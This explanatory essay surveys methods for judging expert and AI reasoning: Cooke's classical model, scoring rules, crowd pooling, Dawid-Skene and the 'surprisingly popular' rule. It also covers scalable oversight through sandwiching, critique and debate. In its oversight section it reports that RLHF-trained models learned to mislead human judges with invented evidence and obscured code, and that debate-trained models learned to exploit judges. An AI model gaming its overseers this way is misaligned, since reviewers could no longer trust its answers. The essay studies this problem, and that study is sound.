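The usual choice often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In 13 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke collected, a single expert received all the weight, even though the weights could vary from question to question. That looks more like choosing one expert than combining several. Colson and Cooke answer that adding a second expert often only dilutes the best expert's answers. Cooke also insists that analysts aren't rejecting the experts with zero weight, since their numbers still help set the range for each question and the study reports their reasoning.

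### Why a narrow but wrong expert cannot win

In practice, experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges, even though the two scores are multiplied. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of only about three, while accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or millions.

The Great Lakes study shows the effect. The researchers, including Cooke, had to compare the lakes as they are with the lakes as they would be if ocean-going ships and the species they carry had never reached them. Nobody can measure the second case. The nine experts answered 41 target questions about fishing, wildlife viewing and water supplies, and 13 seed questions about figures that federal agencies had not yet published.

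| | Statistical accuracy | Information on the target questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 6 | 0.454 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Expert 2 | 0.097 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Expert 9 | 0.000000002 | 2.34 | 0 |
| All nine, equal weights | 0.044 | 0.28 | – |
| Performance weights | 0.928 | 0.42 | – |

Expert 9 gave the most concentrated answers on the panel, with an information score more than five times Expert 6's but an accuracy score over 200 million times lower. The other six experts also scored below 0.001 for accuracy and received no weight.

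The equally weighted forecast narrowly failed the usual 0.05 test, and its 90% ranges were on average 34% wider than those of the performance-weighted forecast. From the performance-weighted answers, the researchers estimated losses of about $138 million a year. Most of this was damage to sport fishing, which they estimated at $106 million, with a 5% chance of more than $800 million.

The two experts' combined forecast scored 0.928, the highest score possible with 13 seed questions. That score is less impressive than it looks because the analysts had picked the cutoff that made the forecast score best on those same questions. Whether such weights help on new questions is a separate dispute.

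### Choosing the seed questions

The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. This assumption fails when the seed questions test general knowledge, such as the population of Venice, an example from Colson and Cooke. Experts answer these questions no better than other people, and their answers don't predict how well they judge matters in their own field.

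Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about the same subject as the targets, with answers that will come out soon after the experts reply. If the target is the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, experts could be asked for the shares in recent years, just before the official report on those years appears. The next best choices are unpublished past figures on the same subject and forthcoming figures on a neighbouring one. Past figures on a neighbouring subject are a last resort, though sometimes nothing else exists. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species in which nobody had studied it, so the seed questions covered the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

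The test questions should make experts reason under uncertainty as the target questions do, not just recall facts. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a panel with a full day and no more than 35 target questions. Specialists should help write the test questions, but those who do can't then serve as judges. Finding suitable questions is hard, and the effort is wasted if readers don't accept that they test the right skill.

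The questions also need to be independent of one another, which analysts seldom check. Suppose all the seed questions in the dosing case concern one hospital that had an unusual year. A sound expert would then miss several answers for the same reason, but the formula would count each miss as separate evidence of poor judgment. Calleo (2026) simulated this problem in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. In the worst case, 68% of well-calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Calleo also examined three real studies on political violence, conflict and the economy, and estimated that their 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would.

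Only about 27% of experts in the 33 studies scored above 0.05. For published studies, Calleo considers cases in which related questions cut the effective number of questions by up to half. Halving it would raise a score of 0.005 to about 0.09, so some experts who seemed inaccurate may have been unlucky in their questions. But a score of 0.0001 would rise only to about 0.014, and about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001.

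### Comparing scoring rules

The classical model measures accuracy and information separately and combines them only at the final step. Most other scoring rules, the formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a score, combine them from the start. Many of these rules are "strictly proper", meaning that experts can expect their best score only by stating their true beliefs. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, argue that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality.

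Their main example uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 of the days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days, and so on, which is perfect calibration. For the second, it rains on 1 day in each group below 50% and on 99 days in each group above, which is bad calibration. Yet the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34. A score based on the logarithm of the stated probability also favours the second forecaster.

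Cooke warns against basing any decision on the second forecaster's numbers. That is right for someone who needs the probabilities themselves, for example to model flood risk. But someone deciding only whether to take an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster. If they expected rain whenever the forecast was above 50%, they would be right on 99% of days with the second forecaster and 75% with the first.

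Nane and Cooke also tried a new measure of accuracy. They adapted the continuous ranked probability score, which compares an expert's whole distribution with the true value, so that it works across questions with different units. Unlike the chi-square score, it doesn't rely on an approximation that is poor for small numbers of questions. They used it to weight 526 experts from 49 studies, who had made 6,761 forecasts, and measured the combined forecasts with the usual statistical accuracy score. The median score was 0.34 with the new weights, 0.29 with equal weights, and 0.55 with the classical model's weights and its usual cutoff. This comparison favours the classical model because it uses that model's own score on the same questions that set the weights.

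Nane and Cooke also looked at the expert in each study whose best guesses had the smallest average percentage error. These experts' median accuracy score was only 0.02. Making a close guess and knowing how close it is seem to be largely different skills.

*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compared five measures of accuracy, using the same 49 studies and simulated experts with known faults. The 2024 measure failed to detect experts who always guessed too high, and it gave better scores to underconfident experts. Rongen and colleagues advise against using it and recommend keeping the chi-square score as the default. Nane and Cooke, who both co-wrote the paper, were rejecting their own proposal, although the chi-square score is also Cooke's.

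The number of experts who count as accurate depends heavily on the measure. Only 27% of the experts passed the 0.05 mark with the chi-square score, but 62% passed with another standard test, Cramér–von Mises, under the usual assumptions, mainly because that test is less sensitive to overconfidence. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights were more accurate than equal weights by every measure except the 2024 one.

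### Seed questions for reasoning traces

Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should have exactly the same form as the target questions, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities were related. Someone who grades a reasoning trace gives a verdict rather than a range, so an overseer testing whether a pharmacologist notices the wrong weight in a formula needs seed traces, some sound and some with errors the overseer already knows about or has planted.

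Two numbers then describe a judge who passes or fails each trace. The hit rate is the share of faulty traces the judge fails, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound traces the judge fails. A pharmacologist who fails 16 of 20 faulty dosing traces and 2 of 20 sound ones has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. A nurse who passes every trace has a rate of zero on both, but would still be right about 90% of the time if one real trace in ten were faulty.

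The overseer needs both rates to predict how a judge will do in real work. If 100 of 1,000 real traces were faulty, this pharmacologist would catch 80 of them and wrongly fail 90 of the 900 sound ones, so more than half of the failed traces would be sound.

Testing judges on verdicts takes many more seed questions than testing them on ranges, because a pass or a fail contains much less information than three numbers. Cooke proposed a version of his model for questions with a fixed set of answers, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores. In the example, 16 hits out of 20 are compatible with a true hit rate from about 56% to 94%. An overseer would need each judge to grade roughly 80 faulty traces to reliably tell one who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 60%.

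Judges can provide more information by giving the probability that a trace is faulty. The overseer can then compute a Brier score, usually the squared difference between that probability and the truth, with a faulty trace counted as 1 and a sound one as 0. For a faulty trace, a judge who answers 90% scores 0.01, and one who answers 10% scores 0.81. If half the seed traces are faulty, a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a useful judge should score lower.

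Nane and Cooke's objection to the Brier score matters less here, because the overseer mainly wants to separate good traces from bad ones. A judge like the second rain forecaster would do this almost perfectly, and the overseer could then use the seed results to correct the judge's stated probabilities. This correction works only if the seed traces resemble the real ones. A judge who gets used to a set in which half the traces are faulty may expect too many errors in real work.

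*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts Cooke's model to questions with fixed answers, using language models as the experts. Each model gave a probability for every option in multiple-choice exam questions, and a fifth of the questions in each subject served as seeds. A model's score in a subject was the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and its weight grew exponentially with that score. On the harder of two tests, a panel of seven models weighted this way got 87.8% of the remaining questions right, compared with 83.8% for equal weights and 88.0% for the best single model. Zheng and Zhang call this "Cooke weighting", but it has no cutoff and uses the logarithmic score that Cooke criticises. The models also didn't grade anyone's reasoning, only picked answers. An overseer could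 still weight judges separately in each subject, because a judge who is good at checking drug doses may be poor at checking diagnoses.

The choice of errors to plant matters as much as the choice of score. Arithmetic slips would not test expertise, because a careful lay judge could find them as easily as a pharmacologist. It is better to plant errors that take training to notice, such as using the wrong body weight in the kidney formula, especially where the final dose still looks normal. The overseer should carry each planted error through the later steps, or the judge may catch it only because the numbers don't match. Planting the same error in 20 traces would cause the problem that Calleo describes, because a judge would catch it every time or miss it every time, depending on whether they know about it.

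The original answer key of MedCalc-Bench contained errors that its builders missed, and a set of traces labeled sound could too. The best judge on the panel might be the only one to find these errors, and the overseer would record each finding as a false alarm. When a judge fails a trace labeled sound, the overseer should therefore read the judge's reasons before counting the verdict as a mistake.

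## The case for pooling many non-specialists

Writing good seed traces takes specialist work, and even a judge who does well on them makes mistakes. Advocates of pooling would put less effort into choosing judges and instead collect more verdicts on each trace. Pooling works if most judges are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the theory in 1785. It covers questions with two possible answers, where every judge has the same probability p of being right and the judges' mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

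With seven judges, the majority is right when at least four of them are:

P(majority right) = the sum, for k from 4 to 7, of C(7, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(7 − k)

C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of seven. The table gives the results for seven judges and for 21.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 7 is right | Majority of 21 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 87% | 97% |
| 45% of the time | 39% | 32% |

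The calculation in the first row assumes that web workers' mistakes are independent, which they seldom are. Without that assumption, the row might be less attractive to an overseer who can hire 21 web workers for less than one pharmacologist.

### Mistakes that judges share

Keeping judges apart doesn't make their mistakes independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, people who never meet still tend to make the same mistakes if they have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts, or worked under the same distractions. The hundred workers who grade the dosing trace all read the same clear explanation, and few if any have learned which weight belongs in the formula.

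A simple formula shows how much this costs. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, averaging the grades of n judges removes only as much noise as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Seven judges with a correlation of 0.3 count as 7 / 2.8 = 2.5 independent judges. A hundred count as 3.26, and no crowd can count as more than 1/r, or 3.33, where r is the correlation. The same formula gives 1.8 for the 15 web-design specialists who agreed with one another and were wrong. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes.

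A single correlation can also hide poor performance on the hardest cases. Suppose nine traces in ten are straightforward, and a worker grades these correctly 90% of the time. The tenth contains an error that takes training to see, and a worker catches it 20% of the time. The worker is right 83% of the time overall, which seems to be well above the 50% that Condorcet's theorem requires. A majority of seven such workers would be right on 99.7% of the straightforward traces but would catch only 3% of the hidden errors. Pooling raises the overall score from 83% to 90% but misses most of the hidden errors that a single worker would have caught.

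Adding more workers would not help. Under more realistic versions of the theorem, the majority's accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the evidence leads people toward the right answer, which is 90% in this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible. It also warns that a group can get worse as it grows if the new members are much less competent than the old ones.

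A larger panel can make up for some lack of skill. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts and junior evaluators sorted research pitches into four grades of quality. Leaving out ties, the experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time and the juniors' 40.8%. But the juniors had larger panels, and when the researchers drew junior panels of the same size as the expert ones, the juniors' accuracy fell to 36.1%. Neither group did very well, since guessing would be right 25% of the time. Agreement within each group was also barely better than chance.

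### Estimating errors and answers together

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. The last section's remedy was to test workers on seed questions, but in 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each judge's error rates without known answers. They wanted to recover patients' true responses from records that didn't always match. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their method has been a workhorse of crowdsourcing ever since.

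*DAiSEE* (2016) is a set of video clips labelled with this method for states such as boredom and confusion. The method estimates the correct label for each clip from the votes, calculates how often each judge departed from those estimates, and uses these error rates to estimate the labels again. It then repeats the last two steps until the results meet a stopping rule.

Suppose that, partway through, the algorithm's estimates are that one trace in five is faulty, that judge A fails 90% of faulty traces and 5% of sound ones, and that judges B and C each fail 60% of faulty traces and 40% of sound ones. A fails a trace that B and C pass. If the judges err independently, the two explanations have these weights:

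- faulty: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288
- sound: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0144

The probability that the trace is faulty is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0144), or 67%, even though two of the three judges passed it. When the algorithm next recalculates the judges' error rates, it counts the trace as two-thirds of a faulty trace and one-third of a sound one.

Weighting votes by estimated error rates helps when judges have different weaknesses but fails when they share one, because the algorithm can only identify good judges by their agreement with others. If most workers miss every wrong weight in a kidney formula, the algorithm labels those traces sound and gives the workers low error rates. A pharmacologist among them who fails the traces gets a high false-alarm rate, so her vote counts for less on those traces even though she is right.

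According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model also assumes that judges behave the same way throughout, so a judge's chance of making a mistake depends only on the true label. In practice, a judge who spots an obvious arithmetic slip may miss a subtle one. An extension called GLAD accounts for each item's difficulty, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it as an option when the judges are AI models. GLAD sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the judge's ability and β is how easy the item is. A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1.

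The method also needs plenty of overlapping verdicts. If there are only two judges and they disagree, the votes don't show who is right. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm on just two AI classifiers, but started it from 400 human labels and built in an assumption that the classifiers were usually right. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that when Dawid and Skene published the method, nobody knew whether it would settle on the right answer. An overseer who uses it should still include some seed questions, especially on errors that the crowd is likely to miss.

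### Rescuing a correct minority

When a few people in a crowd know something the rest don't, majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method both tend to choose the answer the rest give. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) suggests also asking each person to predict how others will answer. The overseer then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

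The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, and "no" wins because it gets more votes than predicted.

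Prelec and colleagues explain the logic with two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital in the real world, and 90% would say so if it really were. People who know both figures, but not which world they live in, will predict something in between, so the real vote of 60% falls short of their prediction. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) makes the more general point that an answer most people would give whether or not it was true should be given less weight.

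Giving more weight to confident people doesn't solve the problem. The two sides were about equally confident about Philadelphia. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if the voters are perfectly rational. To show this, they construct two questions with the same votes and the same confidence but opposite correct answers.

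Across 490 questions, their rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, in the one study that used web workers. Those workers usually predicted that answers would split close to 50:50, which leaves the rule little chance to overturn the majority. The rule also had the highest kappa when dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, so it can help a panel of specialists as well as a crowd.

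In another of the studies, art professionals estimated the prices of paintings and other works. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10% chance of doing so. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person. The same loss occurred here with real judges as in the example of the hidden errors. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the loss by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the votes favoured one.

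Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, tested a version of the method for rankings on 1,152 web workers, who ordered countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by auction price. They measured how well the combined ranking correlated with the true one. When workers ranked four items at a time and also predicted the most common ranking, using the predictions raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.54 under one standard voting rule and from 0.40 to 0.62 under another. But the method may not carry over to panels of AI judges. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), it did worse than a simple majority when the voters were language models.

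Suppose the 80 workers who pass the dosing trace expect 90% of the crowd to pass it, and the 20 who fail it expect 80% to. The average prediction is 88% but only 80% pass it, so the rule correctly fails the trace. This works only if some of the 20 know the formula and realise that others don't. If nobody in the crowd knows it, the rule can't help. The rule can also overturn a correct majority when nearly all traces are sound. If 95 of 100 workers pass a sound trace but the average prediction was 97%, the rule will fail it. People didn't grade reasoning in any of these studies, so an overseer would need to try the rule on seed traces first.

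### A crowd that matched lung specialists

The best evidence for crowds in a specialised field comes from medical images. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan et al., 2024), users of a phone app looked for B-lines, bright streaks on a lung ultrasound that can be a sign of heart failure or pneumonia. They classified short video clips as having no B-lines, separate B-lines, or merged B-lines. Anyone could join, and the most accurate users won small cash prizes.

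Six specialists had already labelled 393 clips, and their majority verdict became the reference standard. The researchers used 195 of these clips to train the crowd, showing users the specialists' label after each answer, and kept 198 for the test. Another 1,991 clips had no label at first. Once the best users agreed on a label for one of these, the app used that clip for feedback too.

Over eight days, 426 users gave 99,238 opinions. An opinion counted only if the user had matched the label on at least 80% of their last 50 feedback clips. This filter left 34,363 opinions from 114 users, and the crowd's label for each clip was the majority opinion among those that remained.

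The crowd matched the standard on 87.9% of the test clips, compared with an average of 85.0% for the individual specialists, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the crowd, because each specialist had helped to set the standard. When the researchers scored each specialist against the majority of the other five, the average fell to 80.8%, while the crowd scored 87.4% against the same standards, a difference unlikely to be chance. Seven filtered opinions per clip did almost as well as the full crowd, which had about 41. The formula for the effective number predicts such quickly diminishing returns when judges share the mistakes that remain.

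The overall score conceals a weakness:

| Specialists' majority label | Clips | Crowd | Average specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |

The crowd did better than the specialists on healthy-looking clips, which made up 70% of the test, but got only half of the clips with separate B-lines right. There were only 36 such clips, so the gap between the crowd and the specialists on them could be chance, but this class is the subtlest of the three. If each class counts equally, the crowd scores 76.1% and the average specialist 78.2%. When the specialists' own votes are left out, the crowd is ahead again, 76.9% to 71.2%.

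Of the 114 users whose opinions counted, 53% reported medical experience, and this group supplied 65% of the opinions that counted, so this was not a crowd of lay people. All 114 also learned the task from the specialists' labels and had to keep matching the feedback labels to stay in. The result therefore supports testing judges as much as it supports pooling them.

Since the standard was a majority of specialists, the study can't show that the crowd was right where the specialists were wrong. It also compared a pooled crowd with single specialists, though pooling improves specialists' judgments too. The crowd saved a modest amount of expert time at this scale. The specialists gave about four labels a minute, so one of them could have labelled all 2,384 clips in roughly ten hours. Several of the researchers, including the chief executive, have a financial stake in the company that makes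 the app.

### A crowd that missed the specialists' distinctions

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found a much less capable crowd. They took 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the study, rated the support on 21 questions, such as whether the reply dismissed the person's feelings. The questions came from four rating schemes, some existing and some new. The researchers compared the experts' ratings with those of crowd workers and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model.

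The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating, and 0.60 between the model and the experts' median rating. A median of three ratings contains less noise than one person's rating, so the model's figure doesn't mean that it was better than an expert. The model had also seen three examples with expert scores for each set of conversations. Still, the crowd was compared with the same expert median, and its kappa was far lower.

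The crowd workers mostly erred by rating too high, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one set of conversations, when the experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding 48% of the time. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay people give credit for good intentions. Averaging over a larger crowd would not remove that tendency.

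Kumar and colleagues conclude that combining crowd ratings doesn't close the gap. The direction of the errors supports this conclusion, but their study was a weak test of pooling. One set of conversations had a single crowd rating per conversation, two sets had two to four, and only the last had as many as 11. The study also had no filter like the one in the ultrasound app. Workers on one set had up to an hour of training with feedback, far less practice than the ultrasound users could get.

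The experts may not have been the right standard, either. In one set, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel. The crowd's median kappa with those ratings was 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues point out that crowd workers and support-seekers may both have rated generously out of politeness. But if the overseer wants to know whether a reply comforts people, agreement with communication professors is only indirect evidence.

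### Tasks that suit a crowd

Crowds suit tasks where non-specialists, perhaps after some practice with feedback, are right more often than wrong on every kind of item that matters. Checking a trace's arithmetic, or whether it copied the patient's weight correctly from the notes, is probably such a task. Both checks depend mainly on care, which attentive non-specialists can supply, and different people are likely to make mistakes in different places. Crowds can also recognise visible patterns if specialists provide enough labelled examples.

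It also makes sense to ask crowds about their own reactions, such as whether they find an explanation easy to follow. These questions have no correct answer, so jury theorems don't apply. The overseer is running a survey, and the crowd should resemble the people who will use the model. For example, patients would be better than web workers for judging advice to patients.

A crowd is poorly suited to choosing the right kidney formula, because most people lack the same piece of knowledge. For traces like the one about the antibiotic, an overseer could split the rubric, so that the crowd grades the copying and arithmetic and a pharmacologist grades the choice of formula. Seed questions should cover each kind of error separately, and the overseer should look at the crowd's score on each.

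Duggan and colleagues suggest another way to divide the work, in which specialists see only the items on which the crowd disagrees. On ultrasound clips where at least 80% of the counted opinions agreed, the crowd's label matched the specialists' 96% of the time. The same cut-off would have kept the faulty dosing trace from specialists, because exactly 80 of the 100 workers approved it. An overseer who does this should also send specialists a random sample of the items on which the crowd agreed.

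## The case for a lay judge helped by AI

If nobody in a crowd knows which weight belongs in the kidney formula, adding more people won't help, but they could get the answer from a model. Some researchers therefore want to give lay judges an AI assistant and learn how to make their verdicts trustworthy. Experts would take part only to test whether the method works.

Supporters of a lay judge helped by AI argue that experts are scarce and that models will eventually outpace them. Experts already have time to grade only a small share of what models write, and if a model comes to know more than any pharmacologist, pharmacologists will have to judge a model that knows more than they do, as lay judges do today. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising models that may outperform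 people at most of the skills a task requires.

### How lay judges do without help

Advocates of this position don't want lay judges to work alone, and the evidence supports them. In a 2023 test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, specialists in each subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have scored 25%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people recruited online got 38% right individually on a selection of these questions and 44% by majority vote. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, got 68%.

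People can be bad at checking answers, even though checking an answer should be easier than finding one. Training a model on human approval can make people worse at it, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

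After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, though the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, from 47% to 70% in another, and by 18 points for programs. The story model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests people tended to run.

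The people who judged the programs were studying computer science or electronic engineering, so some training in the subject didn't protect them from being misled, though more time might have. Wen and colleagues also based the reward for programs on two simple automatic tests meant to imitate how people check code. Still, nobody had told the models to mislead anyone.

Researchers have since trained models by having them argue against each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two such studies from 2026. In one, models trained this way exploited flawed rewards less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, the models became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

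### Sandwiching

Researchers who want to test whether help makes lay judges trustworthy need tasks where someone can check the judges' work. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of lay people and experts. The lay people try to get reliable work out of the model by any method they like, but without help from experts or anything experts have written. Once they are satisfied, the experts check how well they did. If the method failed, the researchers change it and start again.

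Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated or mistaken writing. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. Clinicians would then check whether they had succeeded. The aim is a method dependable enough that overseers could eventually skip this check.

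Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, in which people could only chat with the model and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered MMLU questions, which come mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Another answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words and had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Each group had five people and answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

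| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Average person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but not as well as the experts. These results exclude one person from each group who, without help, did far better than the rest. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When the combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. An overseer using the method in practice would not have those answers.

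Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and offered a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest, which would beat both the person alone and the model alone without anyone catching a mistake. That advantage would shrink as models learn what people know. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which could also explain the lower accuracy. Either way, a good team score doesn't prove that the person can tell when the model is wrong.

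### How critique and debate are meant to work

A lay judge could use a second model to list the flaws in an answer. This could help because recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. In the dosing case, the list might include the trace's use of the patient's full weight. The judge didn't know this mattered but could then look it up.

A critic can also invent flaws or miss real ones. In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model meant to find mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

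In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the idea that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. A model defending the faulty trace would have to claim that full weight is correct for very heavy patients, and its opponent could quote a guideline against it. If honest arguments tend to win, models trained to win debates should learn to argue honestly.

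Relying on a lay judge helped by AI fails if the judge can't follow the decisive point. It may also fail if a false argument fits in one sentence but the judge would have to learn a lot of pharmacology to understand why it's wrong.

### Experiments with human judges

The early results were mixed. Carro and colleagues recount that in 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about stories. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a similar experiment in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

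In these experiments, the debaters' advantage was that they could quote a text hidden from the judge. A pharmacologist's expertise is harder to show to a judge. In 2024, other researchers tested debate without a hidden text, using weak models as judges, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Two newer experiments used people who already had opinions, some of them wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning either two debating models or a single adviser. Carro and colleagues tested 507 judges on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the safety of "mirror life". Each debater had three turns of up to 100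 words. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainly by protecting people who were already right. When judges started with the correct answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% still gave it at the end. People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

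But 57.6% is only 7.6 points better than a coin toss. Another group in the same study read a debate and then answered a related question, and their score of 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. Combining the separate verdicts of several judges after the debate raised accuracy to between 62% and 65%, while letting judges discuss the question did not improve it. Confident judges were more reliable, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An overseer could accept those verdicts and send the rest to a specialist.

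The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because it has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In practice, people would ask a model for its best answer. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any such method beat simply asking the model for its best answer.

The gap in ability between model and judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap, but all four succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. This is a serious problem for a position meant for a future in which models surpass people.

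### Checking a model that is usually right

The two experiments by Recchia and colleagues are closer to ordinary checking. Participants saw or could ask for the model's preferred answer, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then chatted with a model that got three of the four right when asked directly. They received advice on how to question it, such as asking for specific facts first. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. The chat raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it helped when the model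 was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that last comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

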